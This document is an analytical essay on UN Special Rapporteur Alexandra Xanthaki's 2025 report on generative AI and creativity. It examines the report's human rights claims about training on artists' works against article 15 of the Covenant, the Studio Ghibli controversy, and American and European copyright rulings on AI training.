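# Alexandra Xanthaki on training generative AI on artists' works: consent, copyright and pay

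## The report and the human right it relies on

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video on request. Companies train it by collecting enormous numbers of existing works and using them to adjust a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the model can produce new material of the same kind. Many of those works are under copyright, and many of their creators object that nobody asked their permission or paid them.

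Alexandra Xanthaki, the United Nations Special Rapporteur in the field of cultural rights, has restated this objection as a human rights claim. In *Artificial intelligence and creativity*, a report to the UN General Assembly, Xanthaki (2025) argued that companies use creative works "without any consent or acknowledgement" and that states must protect authors' "moral and material interests" when companies use those works for training. The second phrase is from a 1966 UN treaty, the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, which protects authors in its article 15 and binds the states that have ratified it. Most of the legal dispute over training concerns copyright, which differs from country to country and which authors often sign away. If authors also have a human right in their work, they may still have a complaint after selling the copyright. Whether they do depends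 on what the right contains, which Xanthaki discusses only briefly.

To train a model, a developer copies the file of a work and converts it into numbers. The training program hides part of the material, such as the next word of a sentence, compares the model's prediction with the original, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the next prediction closer. The finished model mostly keeps patterns that run across many works, though it can sometimes reproduce a particular text or image almost exactly.

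### Xanthaki and her office

Xanthaki is a professor of law at Brunel University London who specialises in the rights of Indigenous peoples in international law. Her Brunel staff page, *Professor Alexandra Xanthaki*, lists books on Indigenous land, self-determination and cultural heritage. The report reflects this background, giving communities whose designs and songs end up in datasets as much attention as individual novelists or illustrators. The UN Human Rights Council appointed her in October 2021, and Brunel University's *From the UN to Brunel* gives her term as six years.

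A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the Council appoints to report on one subject. Rapporteurs are not UN staff and receive no UN salary, according to the introduction to *Francesca Albanese's closing statement at the Third Committee* (2025), which concerns another rapporteur. The cultural rights post dates from a Council decision in 2009, which Ringelheim (2017) sees as a sign of rising interest in a neglected group of rights. Brunel University's *Brunel experts at the United Nations* describes the work as two thematic studies and two formal country visits a year, plus correspondence with governments about specific complaints. A rapporteur cannot make law, award damages or order a company to delete a dataset. Her reports advise states, and their influence depends on how far governments, courts or campaigners use them.

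### How she made the report, and how states received it

The report (UN document A/80/278, dated 30 July 2025) has 70 paragraphs and covers much more than AI training. Xanthaki wants public authorities to control the future of AI and answer for its effects, so that people can use it while keeping their right to creative expression. She acknowledges early on that AI tools offer "amazing support" for creative solutions, but objects that large technology companies, whose main interest is profit, have captured most of these tools.

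Xanthaki begins with seven dangers. Three are to human creativity and dignity, to cultural diversity, and to artists' working conditions. The other four come from data collection, unequal access, bias, and algorithms that steer what people see. She then argues that existing international law is too weak to deal with these dangers, sets out what she calls a cultural rights approach, and closes with recommendations to governments and to everyone who develops or runs AI. She makes her case about artists' works mainly under data collection and working conditions, which together take up about a fifth of the paragraphs.

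Xanthaki relied heavily on a questionnaire for evidence. It went to states, UN agencies, national human rights institutions, academics, cultural workers and civil society organisations, according to the UN Human Rights Office's *Call for contributions on artificial intelligence and creativity* (2025). She received 86 responses and cites nearly forty of them. Many of the submissions she cites on training and pay come from organisations that represent creators, including the Society of Audiovisual Authors, the Writers' Guild of Great Britain, the performers' union Equity and the International Federation of Actors. She names OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Stability AI in the text but cites no submission from any of them.

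The submissions could still be right. Unions and guilds are well placed to know what contracts their members are offered, but less so to know what goes on inside AI companies, and Xanthaki sometimes relies on them for that. She writes that AI companies clearly "do not want to enter into licensing agreements". Her support for this is a quotation from the Society of Audiovisual Authors, whose members would be negotiating against those companies.

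According to NORRAG's *Latest Report of Special Rapporteur in the Field of Cultural Rights* (2025), Xanthaki was due to present the report on 31 October 2025 to the General Assembly's Third Committee, where UN member states discuss social and human rights questions. The dialogue took place that day. In the Permanent Mission of Azerbaijan to the United Nations' *Statement at the Third Committee* (2025), a diplomat called her concerns about cultural diversity "indeed alarming" and asked for responsible AI in line with each society's ethical norms. He did not mention authors' consent or pay.

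India was less friendly. NDTV's *India slams UN report claiming threat to culture, calls it inaccurate* quotes Indra Hang Subba, a member of parliament speaking for India, who found "no empirical data" for a decline in demand for the country's traditional cultural expressions. In the short passage at issue, Xanthaki had written that falling demand and exploitative middlemen already threaten these traditions in India, and that AI imitation makes matters worse. Her source is a single submission from five contributors at a centre for cyber law and AI, and she gives no figures for demand. Subba's point about the evidence is therefore fair, but it doesn't address Xanthaki's separate claim that AI systems imitate artisans without credit or payment. Two governments' remarks are also a poor guide to what states in general think of her argument about training.

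### What article 15 contains

Article 15 of the Covenant puts several rights side by side:

- 15(1)(a): everyone's right to take part in cultural life.
- 15(1)(b): everyone's right to enjoy "the benefits of scientific progress and its applications".
- 15(1)(c): everyone's right "to benefit from the protection of the moral and material interests" that result from a scientific, literary or artistic work of their own.
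- 15(3): an undertaking by states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity".

Xanthaki opens her report with cultural life, creative freedom and authors' interests. Of the article's provisions, she discusses 15(3) most fully, reading it as everyone's right to be creative in all fields of life, at work as much as in the arts. She never discusses 15(1)(b), the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. This is a gap, because a generative model is clearly such an application, and a government that wanted to permit training could defend itself with the same article she uses against it. It could also argue that 15(3) protects research as well as art.

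The United States has not ratified the covenant that contains article 15, so it has no treaty duty to carry out the article. *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, shows that the United States signed on 5 October 1977 and gives no date of ratification. The United Kingdom, China, India, Japan, France and Germany are all parties. *Whither the United States on Economic, Social, and Cultural Rights?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, confirms the American position and adds that the United States had a central part in putting such rights into the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Article 27 of the Declaration protects authors in almost the same words as article 15(1)(c), but the Declaration is not a treaty. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all have their headquarters in the United States,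 and an author who wants to stop one of them in an American court has to rely on American law.

### Why the right is not copyright

The fullest official explanation of "moral and material interests" is *General Comment No. 17* (2006), by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, adopted the text in November 2005, according to UN Geneva's *Committee Adopts General Comment* (2005). A general comment does not bind states as the treaty does, but it carries weight because the Committee examines their compliance. Xanthaki does not cite it, which is odd, since it supports her argument in some ways and complicates it in others.

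The Committee warns against equating the human right with intellectual property, because only the human beings who created a work, individually or as a group or community, can hold the human right. A company can own a copyright, but it has no claim under 15(1)(c). Owners can also license, trade or forfeit intellectual property, whereas a human right stays with the person. In the Committee's view, the human right safeguards the personal link between authors and their creations, and the basic material interests they need for an adequate standard of living. Intellectual property regimes, it says, "primarily protect business and corporate interests and investments".

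Suppose a songwriter has sold all her rights to a record label, and the label licenses its catalogue to an AI company. The rights holder has consented, which may settle the matter under copyright. But the songwriter is still the author, and the deal can fall short of her human right under 15(1)(c) if nobody credits her or she cannot live from her work. Xanthaki does not consistently distinguish authors from rights holders. In one recommendation she asks governments to protect "right holders' moral and material interests" in training, and in another she refers to "human authors". Only the second wording fits the Committee's reading.

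The Committee says that moral interests include an author's right to be recognised as the creator of the work and to object to any distortion or other derogatory treatment that would harm his or her honour and reputation. Material interests concern income, and the Committee requires less protection for them than many artists would like. Protection must be effective, but it need not match present copyright law or last for the author's lifetime. A one-time payment, or an exclusive right to exploit the work for a limited period, can be enough if it serves the purpose of an adequate standard of living. The general comment does not spell out a right to veto every use of a work or to receive a royalty on every use.

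The text is closer to Xanthaki's position on use without permission. The Committee says that states "must prevent the unauthorized use" of works that modern technology makes easy to reach or copy. It did not have generative AI in mind in 2005, but works that a developer can download from the web and copy into a dataset seem to fit the description. The Committee gives two examples of how states could comply. One is collective administration, in which a society manages authors' rights and payments on their behalf. The other is a law that makes users tell authors about each use and pay them adequately. Both are compatible with a system in which authors are notified and paid but cannot refuse. When the Committee mentions "free, prior and informed consent", it is writing about Indigenous authors.

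### When a state may limit the right

Under article 4 of the Covenant, a state may limit these rights only by law, in ways compatible with their nature, and solely to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society". The Committee sets a stricter test than the text, requiring that a limitation pursue a legitimate aim and be strictly necessary for the general welfare, and that a state with several options choose the least restrictive. It adds that a limitation may sometimes require compensation for the use of a work in the public interest.

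A government that lets companies train on protected works without permission might therefore have to explain what public good it is pursuing and why a milder rule, such as one requiring payment, would not have achieved it. It could answer that the Committee also tells states not to unduly favour authors' private interests, and to duly consider the public's interest in broad access to their works. The Committee's examples of the harm excessive protection can do concern the cost of medicines, seeds and schoolbooks. Cheap access to an image generator is a weaker case than any of those, while a model that helps with medical research or schooling might be a stronger one. The general comment does not specify how much weight each should have.

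### Who owes what to whom

The Committee says a state has three duties: to respect the right by not interfering with it, to protect it against interference by third parties, and to fulfil it by providing laws, remedies and support. The duty to protect matters most when a private company trains a model. A state can violate this duty by doing nothing, for example by failing to ensure that third parties compensate authors for "any unreasonable prejudice" from unauthorised use. States must also consult authors or their representatives before taking significant decisions that affect these interests, which could help artists whose governments are rewriting copyright law.

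It is harder to say how much this requires of states in practice. Under article 2 of the Covenant, states promise to realise the rights "progressively", within their available resources. The Committee nevertheless treats some obligations as immediate, including effective legislation, protection of authorship and basic material interests, and equal access to remedies. But it also allows each state "a considerable margin of discretion" in choosing its measures. A country with a working copyright law and affordable courts could probably argue that it has met its obligations, even if its artists dislike the result.

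Companies are not parties to the Covenant. The Committee says that only states are accountable for complying with it, and urges them to consider regulating business. To address companies directly, Xanthaki uses the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding text that the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, every business has an "independent responsibility" to respect human rights and should carry out due diligence by identifying its effects on those rights, preventing or mitigating the harmful ones, and accounting for what it has done. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights made the same concept the centre of a report on digital technologies in June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*.

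An AI developer's due diligence would presumably start with finding out whose works are in its training data. But an artist cannot sue under the Principles. An illustrator in Lyon who discovers her drawings in a dataset can bring a copyright claim against the company under the applicable national law, but her complaint under article 15 would be against France, for failing to protect her.

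## Consent, authorship and the claim that training violates artists' rights

Xanthaki makes her main case against training on artists' works in three paragraphs, 17 to 19, under the heading of data collection. She does not number her steps, but they run roughly like this:

1. Companies gather cultural material from every source they can reach, usually without asking the people who made it and without crediting them.
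2. Works lose their meaning on the way into a dataset. Companies take music "in a piecemeal way", alter communities' designs arbitrarily, and value sacred and trivial material alike only as input to a product.
3. The companies become the new "owners" and use the material mainly for profit.
4. Creators have no effective way to appeal, and no right to have their data erased or kept out in the first place.
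5. International human rights law has not stopped any of this, so states must act.

The first step is the easiest to accept, because AI developers who plead fair use in American courts don't dispute that they used works without a license. Xanthaki overstates the fourth step, because a few paragraphs later she describes a European rule that lets rights holders opt out of data mining, though she thinks the rule works badly.

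A more general problem is that Xanthaki uses the word "data" for drawings, music, sacred designs and people's personal records alike. Someone whose private history ends up in a dataset wants it kept secret, but a novelist publishes a book so that strangers will read it, so her complaint has to be about something else, such as the lack of payment or credit. Xanthaki also asserts most of this argument without supporting it. Her three paragraphs have only two footnotes, one to UNESCO guidelines that mention privacy and the other to a newspaper article about Studio Ghibli.

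### What the argument leaves out

Xanthaki does not use the phrase "moral and material interests" in any of these paragraphs. It, or a close variant, appears only in her opening paragraph and in two recommendations, one of which is for licensing that protects human authors. Authors' interests are also not among the seven elements of her "cultural rights approach" (paragraphs 57 to 67), where one would expect the right to feature. Those elements range from cultural diversity and bias to human oversight. The closest she comes is a sentence on sharing benefits with creators. She builds the approach mainly on creative freedom, arguing that AI must not take over the spaces that people need for their own creativity.

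Creative freedom is an awkward basis for a complaint about training. A company that trains a model on an illustrator's drawings does not stop her from drawing. It may discourage her from sharing new work, but this effect is indirect and Xanthaki does not show how large it is. Creative freedom also protects people who borrow from others' work. A commentary on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog about the EU copyright case Pelham II points out that artistic freedom was originally brought into copyright to help users and follow-on creators. Someone who makes satirical collages with an image generator could claim the same freedom that Xanthaki claims for the illustrator.

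A reader who wants to argue from article 15(1)(c) therefore has to complete the argument, and the hardest step is showing that training harms an author's moral interests. Training does not obviously deny her credit or distort her work. The developer copies the file, which may infringe copyright, but does not publish an altered version or put another name on it. Those things can happen later, when a finished model reproduces a passage without credit or a user has it rewrite a story. Xanthaki asks for safeguards against AI that distorts creative works, but a developer could comply with a ban on distorted outputs and still train on any work.

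One could reply that a model differs from a human reader in two ways, which Miltner, Moruzzi and colleagues (2025) describe in *BRAID Researchers' Response to the call for contributions*, a submission to Xanthaki's inquiry. No human could take in as much material as a model does, and human creators look for the outlier, while a model tends toward the statistical average. Both differences may matter for competition, and so for income, but neither explains the moral harm. If a poet suffers no dishonour when one person learns from her poems, it is hard to see why she would when a model learns from them along with millions of other texts, since her share in what the model learns is, if anything, smaller.

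Geiger (2024), a law professor in Rome, supplies the missing steps in *Elaborating a Human Rights-Friendly Copyright Framework for Generative AI*, and they lead to a different conclusion from Xanthaki's. He begins with freedom of expression and the right to science and culture, including article 15(1)(a) and (b), and derives a right to train AI systems for artistic and scientific purposes. He then derives a duty to pay authors for commercial use from article 15(1)(c), unless a competing human right justifies using the work for free. He turns to moral interests last, and cautiously allows that an author may object to training in limited circumstances. The objection gets stronger as the human rights case for training gets weaker.

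Geiger's example is a model trained to produce racist works. An author could reasonably feel that any contribution to such a model dishonours her, even if no output resembles her own writing. This is the only way that training itself, rather than some later output, plausibly harms a moral interest. The argument is narrow, and for an ordinary commercial image generator, Geiger's reasoning would normally give the illustrator a payment but no veto.

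### Images in the style of Studio Ghibli

Xanthaki gives one example of a named artist, Hayao Miyazaki, who founded the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli. In March 2025 OpenAI released a new image generator in ChatGPT, and users began turning photographs and internet memes into pictures that looked like the studio's films. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Inside the history of ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images*, describe a German entrepreneur who did this with a photo of his cat and considered hanging the result on the wall. OpenAI had programmed the tool to refuse requests for a living artist's style but permit "broader studio styles". Miyazaki was alive, and the studio's style is to a large extent his, so the rule gave him little protection. The Decoder's *Studio Ghibli founder Hayao Miyazaki's viral AI criticism lacks crucial context* calls the distinction between artist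 and studio styles seemingly arbitrary.

Xanthaki objects that OpenAI made this possible although Miyazaki "has been explicitly opposing AI for decades". Her source, *Hayao Miyazaki’s ‘disgusted’ thoughts on AI resurface following Studio Ghibli trend* (Evans, 2025), reports on the renewed attention to remarks he made in 2016. A documentary crew filmed Miyazaki watching a demonstration of AI animation in which a writhing body dragged itself along by its head. The presenter suggested that such movements might suit zombies. Miyazaki thought of a disabled friend who finds it hard to do a high five, and called the animation "an insult to life itself". He added that he would never want the technology in his own work.

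The Decoder concludes that the footage does not support claims that Miyazaki rejects AI in general, though his remark that humanity is losing confidence in itself suggests a broader scepticism. Neither he nor the studio had commented on the ChatGPT images at the time. He did refuse in 2016, but that refusal concerned his own films, and one refusal nine years before the images does not amount to decades of opposition.

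Copyright covers a particular drawing, film or character but generally not style, so a young animator can learn to draw like Miyazaki without his permission. Josh Weigensberg, a lawyer whom O'Brien and Parvini interviewed, accepts this as a general principle but warns that people often say "style" when they mean something more specific. He suggests that one could freeze a frame of *Spirited Away* and find identical or substantially similar elements in an AI image. Even then the law may allow the imitation. Westkamp (2025) expects machine use of creators' features to hurt their feelings but thinks EU exceptions for caricature, parody and pastiche appear to permit it.

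Whether OpenAI trained on the studio's films, and had a licence to do so, is a separate question. OpenAI did not answer when the Associated Press asked about a licence. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of Art*, Polymenopoulou (2023) tries to join the two issues by arguing that training on visual art should require a licence because the developer copies "an entire style" and not just extracts. This describes well what many artists resent, but it is a weak copyright argument, because an artist with no exclusive right to a style does not gain one when a developer copies the whole style.

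A moral interest in reputation might be a stronger basis for objecting. The artist Karla Ortiz, who was suing other makers of image generators, told O'Brien and Parvini that OpenAI was using Studio Ghibli's name, work and reputation to promote its products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a Ghibli-style portrait his profile picture. This complaint is about unwanted association, and it would be just as strong if OpenAI had licensed every picture in the dataset. It supports limits on what the company may offer and advertise, but has little bearing on training.

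When Japanese companies complained to OpenAI about its video generator Sora 2, they relied on copyright. CODA is a trade group whose members include Studio Ghibli, according to GamesRadar+. In an October request to OpenAI, CODA (2025) argued that copying works during training may infringe copyright if the model then reproduces specific works or produces something similar. This claim is narrower than Xanthaki's because it makes the wrong done in training depend on the model's output. OpenAI told CODA in March 2026 that it was ending Sora 2. In *Receipt of Report from OpenAI Regarding the Termination of the “Sora2” Service* (2026), CODA warns that other companies offer similar services.

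### Designs that belong to a community

Xanthaki calls copyright "especially ill-suited" to protecting traditional cultural expressions, such as a people's patterns, songs and dances. Copyright normally requires an identifiable author and expires after a fixed term. A motif that weavers have handed down for centuries has no identifiable author, and any term would have expired long ago. She also quotes a submission on India that attributes the problem to the communal nature of such art and the difficulty of enforcement.

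Her example comes from fashion, where AI tools produce prints "inspired" by Maori or Nigerian motifs without mentioning where the motifs came from or who designed them. She says this strips the motifs of the cultural memory that gives them meaning. The step about moral interests is much easier to supply here, because printing a ceremonial pattern on a beach towel distorts it even if every line is accurate. Communities can also hold the right in Article 15(1)(c), so she could have based this part of her case directly on authors' interests, but she doesn't. She also doesn't identify a particular garment or company.

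Leaving such material out of datasets can also do harm. Xanthaki argues that AI misrepresents minorities partly because training data contains too little of their culture, yet she warns that adding more without consent can take away communities' control over how others portray them. Her solution is free, prior and informed consent, which lets a community refuse before anyone collects its material. She cites Michael Running Wolf's work at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, to document and revive Indigenous languages with communities that agree to the use of their data. Consent is harder to organise when several peoples share a motif, or when members of one community disagree about who may speak for it, and she does not discuss either case.

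It is also unclear whether Xanthaki wants the same rule for individual artists. In the cultural rights approach, she asks for free, prior and informed consent for Indigenous peoples and local populations, but only "active and meaningful participation" for other people whose data companies have used. She goes further in her recommendations, where she writes that individual and collective authors "must retain control" over the collection and use of their data. A novelist who was consulted but overruled would have participated without controlling how her data was used.

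Governments have been negotiating over traditional expressions for years at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, and WIPO's *IGC 52 Summary* (2026) shows the talks were still going on in March 2026. The United States takes nearly the opposite view to Xanthaki's. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO, 2026) says any new protection must be compatible with the existing intellectual property system and must work at national level before countries adopt it globally.

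*Governing AI for the Cultural Commons: Beyond Intellectual Property* is an issue brief by the UNESCO Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics and Policy, published by IT for Change in June 2026. It starts from a similar position to Xanthaki's on the limits of copyright. But a "commons" is usually a resource that people share under agreed rules, while her term, "data sovereignty", suggests a power to keep others out, which a community with sacred designs would need.

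### Whether a machine can be creative

Xanthaki also argues that purely synthetic material "is not creative, but rather an automatic addition", however good its quality. Her first reason is that a person who writes a poem or cooks a dish makes conscious decisions and draws on memory, emotion and family. Her second is that AI "can learn only from what existed before" and infers whatever is most likely to come next, so its output amounts to an "average Internet".

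Later evidence undermines the second reason. Xanthaki counts science and engineering as fields of creativity, and in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well computers can approximate the solutions to hard optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new. Such a construction is hard to describe as an average of earlier papers. Evidently a system can learn from existing work and still produce something that was not in it, as people do.

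Her first reason still holds, because producing a proof does not show that the system meant anything by it. Miltner and colleagues treat the two issues separately. They cite the philosopher Margaret Boden, who defines creativity as the ability to produce new, surprising and valuable ideas or artefacts. The proof seems to meet that definition. But they also argue that a process is creative only if an agent carries it out with enough intention. Whether an AI system could ever meet that condition is a question for the philosophy of mind, and producing better pictures or theorems will not answer it.

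Some artists who work with AI object to drawing the line this way. In October 2026 Pope Leo XIV wrote of an "ontological difference" between art and what machines generate. Yavuz (2026), in *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art*, replies that this is a false dichotomy, since artists have always used tools, including ones not made for art. The letter's best example is Jon Rafman, who built a body of work from Google Street View screenshots. The cameras had no artistic purpose, and Rafman's contribution was choosing the images.

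This is a stronger objection to the Pope's view than to that of Xanthaki, who accepts that AI "can be used creatively" and criticizes only purely synthetic content. Yavuz, on the artists' side, concedes that AI can generate images without purpose or craft. Miltner and colleagues also mention artists who train models on their own works or on ethically sourced material, which would answer Xanthaki's objection about consent as well. Xanthaki quotes their submission on the commercial pressure to use AI but doesn't mention these artists.

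Several of the harms Xanthaki lists under creativity have little to do with whose works are in the dataset. She fears that people who delegate their thinking to AI will lose skills and have none to pass on, because a doctoral researcher learns through repetitive searching and an artisan learns by looking after tools. This concern would apply equally to a model trained only on licensed works.

Her example from publishing bears more directly on authors. Citing a publishers' association, she reports that Amazon and other platforms present AI-generated books as works by authors, and that some of these books appropriate the identities of real writers. Putting a novelist's name on a book she did not write clearly harms her reputation, and her readers pay for something they did not want. This case fits the Committee's account of moral interests better than any other in the report. But the wrong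 lies in the false name, and it would be the same whether a person or a machine wrote the book, and however good the book was.

The legal claim does not depend on the view that machines cannot create. Even if a model were as creative as any painter, an illustrator would still be the author of the drawings used to train it, and she would still have whatever interests article 15(1)(c) protects. The view could help the claim only with the missing step about harm. Xanthaki describes AI as "an automatic and repetitive copy or imitation of human creativity", and if that were literally true, every output would be a kind of copying, which would make harm easier to show. But an argument built on that description would now have to explain why the new mathematics is not a counterexample.

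Strictly requiring a human author can hurt human artists. Polymenopoulou explains that an American statute protects some visual artists against mutilation or distortion of their work, but only if the work qualifies for copyright. An artist who works heavily with AI may therefore lose her moral rights along with her copyright. Polymenopoulou regards the human-author requirement as a short-term solution and expects AI works to become copyrightable eventually.

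Yet Polymenopoulou (2024), in *Rembrandt's Missing Piece*, proposes much the same remedy as Xanthaki. Polymenopoulou argues that copyright law has not dealt effectively with infringement on this scale and that countries disagree about which AI works it covers. Lawyers should therefore draw on states' positive obligations under article 15 and on due diligence by AI companies. Polymenopoulou also applies human rights law to artists who use AI, whose freedom of expression carries "duties and responsibilities".

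## Copyright exceptions and the choice between opt-out and opt-in

Whether an artist can legally stop a company from training on her work depends mostly on copyright exceptions. In paragraphs 20 to 24, Xanthaki describes the American and European rules, mentions several lawsuits, and asks states to adopt an opt-in model. She expects little from the lawsuits, which in her view "involve big companies fighting over who will control and benefit from" individuals' creative work.

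That fairly describes the cases she picked. When she wrote, three record companies were suing the music generators Suno and Udio, the picture agency Getty Images was suing Stability AI, and Indian publishers were suing OpenAI. But the description does not fit two cases she leaves out, both brought by authors, which led to two of the most important American rulings on training.

### Fair use in American courts

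A developer who copied works without permission can plead fair use in the United States. Judges decide case by case, on four factors that Jensen (2026), in *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*, sets out for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the defendant used
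- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Under the first factor, courts ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it serves a new purpose or adds something new. Since developers normally copy whole works, arguments in training cases tend to focus on this question and on the use's effect on the market.

Xanthaki cites one fair use decision, Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, from February 2025. She reports that the court rejected an AI developer's defence because the use was commercial and not transformative. She doesn't mention that Ross's product was a search engine for lawyers, which answered legal questions with passages from existing judicial opinions and generated no new text.

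Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages graded by how well they answered it. The contractors who wrote the memos based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions in its Westlaw database. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of these headnotes.

The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit affirmed the decision on 29 September 2026, so Xanthaki's example has held up. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the court, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's AI was not generative. Ross's wish to compete directly with Westlaw and its use of the headnotes for a very similar purpose counted against it.

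Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning reaches. Madigan (2026) argues the point in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for doing fair use a disservice. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested in pending AI cases almost immediately. The reasoning would presumably help an illustrator against an image generator sold to the magazines that used to hire her more than it would help a novelist against a chatbot that people mainly use for email.

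The two rulings Xanthaki omits were issued on 23 and 25 June 2025, about five weeks before the date on her report. According to a note on the cover, she submitted the report late to include the most recent information, which makes the omission harder to understand.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. It had also bought printed books, removed their bindings and scanned the pages. Jensen explains that the judge treated training on the books and keeping a library of them as separate uses. The judge ruled that training was fair use, and so was scanning the purchased copies, but he refused to treat the pirated library copies as mere training copies. The case then settled. On the judge's reasoning, a developer that buys one copy of a novel can train on it without the novelist's consent, and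 the novelist earns at most the royalty on that copy.

In Kadrey v. Meta, thirteen authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models and lost. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Judge Chhabria found the use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm. They had presented no meaningful evidence of "market dilution", in which large numbers of machine-made works lower the value of the originals. But he took the idea seriously, writing that no earlier case had involved a use as transformative and as capable of diluting the market as this one. Authors with better evidence might therefore win. MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the claimants, who include Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz, asked him for permission to appeal.

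Neither ruling settles the matter for other authors. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that each judge decided on the evidence before him, and adds that the US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training may be fair use and some may not. Still, someone who knew only Xanthaki's account would think American courts were siding with creators. The omitted cases would have supported her broader complaint, since the authors in them failed to establish that training needs their consent.

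### Mining and opting out in the European Union

EU law has no general fair use defence, but the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market has two exceptions for text and data mining. Text and data mining covers any automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and correlations.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Rights holders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for mining, including for profit, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For works on the public internet, the reservation should take a form such as a machine-readable notice. Neither article requires the user to pay.

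Xanthaki quotes article 3 without objecting to it. Her objection to the opt-outs under article 4 is practical. She calls them "very problematic" because companies are opaque about what they use and exploit how little individuals and communities know about what is in the data. An illustrator can put a notice on her own website, but not on a client's site or on a fan's blog that has copied her drawings. She may not find out that her drawings are in the data until the company has already trained the model.

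The EU's AI Act deals with part of this problem by requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs and to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training data. But Jensen reports that the trade body News Media Europe found the official template for these summaries "alarmingly superficial". On 30 July 2025, the date on Xanthaki's report, a coalition of rights holders called the measures for carrying out the Act a missed opportunity.

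Better evidence for her view appeared in December 2025, after she had finished, when the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google. The Commission is examining whether publishers must give up their place in Google's search results to keep their work out of its AI answers, and whether people who upload videos to YouTube must let Google train on them. If the allegations are true, a right to opt out is of little use when the company collecting the work also controls access to the audience.

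The same facts weaken an opt-in, which helps artists only if they can realistically refuse. A platform could comply by adding a permission clause to its terms of service, and a musician who needs the platform would accept it.

### What Xanthaki asks for

In paragraph 24, Xanthaki asks states to establish transparency "across the entire AI life cycle" and standard protocols for an opt-in model on the internet. She says people who use AI systems should be able to learn where the data came from, how the company trained the model, who was involved and what the system is for. She notes that some artists now make invisible changes to their works to stop AI systems from learning from them, and says this cannot be the way forward. She does not explain who would give permission, whether researchers would need it too, or what should happen to existing models.

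Her final recommendations do not mention the opt-in model. She asks governments to protect rights holders' interests in training, "including through transparency requirements", and asks everyone involved in AI to develop licensing that gives artists fair pay and "meaningful control". She also says that authors must keep control of their data. These recommendations could mean an opt-in, but a government with a well-run opt-out register could plausibly say it had followed them. The omission matters because governments are more likely to act on a list of recommendations than on a sentence in the middle of a report.

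Transparency would help under either system. An author who cannot find out whether a company used her book cannot prove infringement, enforce an opt-out or negotiate a licence. To address this, French senators proposed a bill in December 2025 that would require courts to presume that an AI system had used a protected work if the evidence made this likely. The company would then have to prove otherwise.

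### European and Indian cases

Xanthaki cites an early judgment in Getty Images v. Stability AI, from January 2025. The High Court in London later dismissed Getty's claim of secondary infringement, holding that Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, is not an "infringing copy" because it does not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. The ruling concerned the finished model, so it leaves open whether a company needs a licence to copy pictures in Britain to train a model.

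A Munich court reached a result more favourable to creators in GEMA v. OpenAI, a case brought by a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers. The court held that OpenAI infringed copyright both because its models had memorised song lyrics and because its chatbot reproduced them, and that the mining exception covered neither. The result differed from London's partly because the Munich court found copies inside the model and the High Court did not. GEMA's win does not help an author whose work a model has learned from but not memorised. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the same court has since ruled in GEMA's case against Suno.

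Another German court, in Hamburg, ruled on datasets in a case against LAION, which compiles lists of links to online images that developers can use for training. The court held that copying works to make such a list could count as mining for scientific research. It also rejected the argument that the exceptions cannot cover generative AI because legislators did not have it in mind in 2019. The complainant appealed.

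The Delhi High Court case was pending when Xanthaki wrote. She describes the claimants as a group of newspaper and book publishers, but the order she cites comes from a suit by the news agency ANI.

Like Company v. Google is the first case on generative AI to come before the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In it, a Hungarian publisher objects to the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advises the Court not to answer the questions about training, since nothing suggests that Google trained on this publisher's articles. He discusses them anyway, but warns that some of his views are provisional. He accepts that training involves copying, but sees no reason to exclude it from the mining exception.

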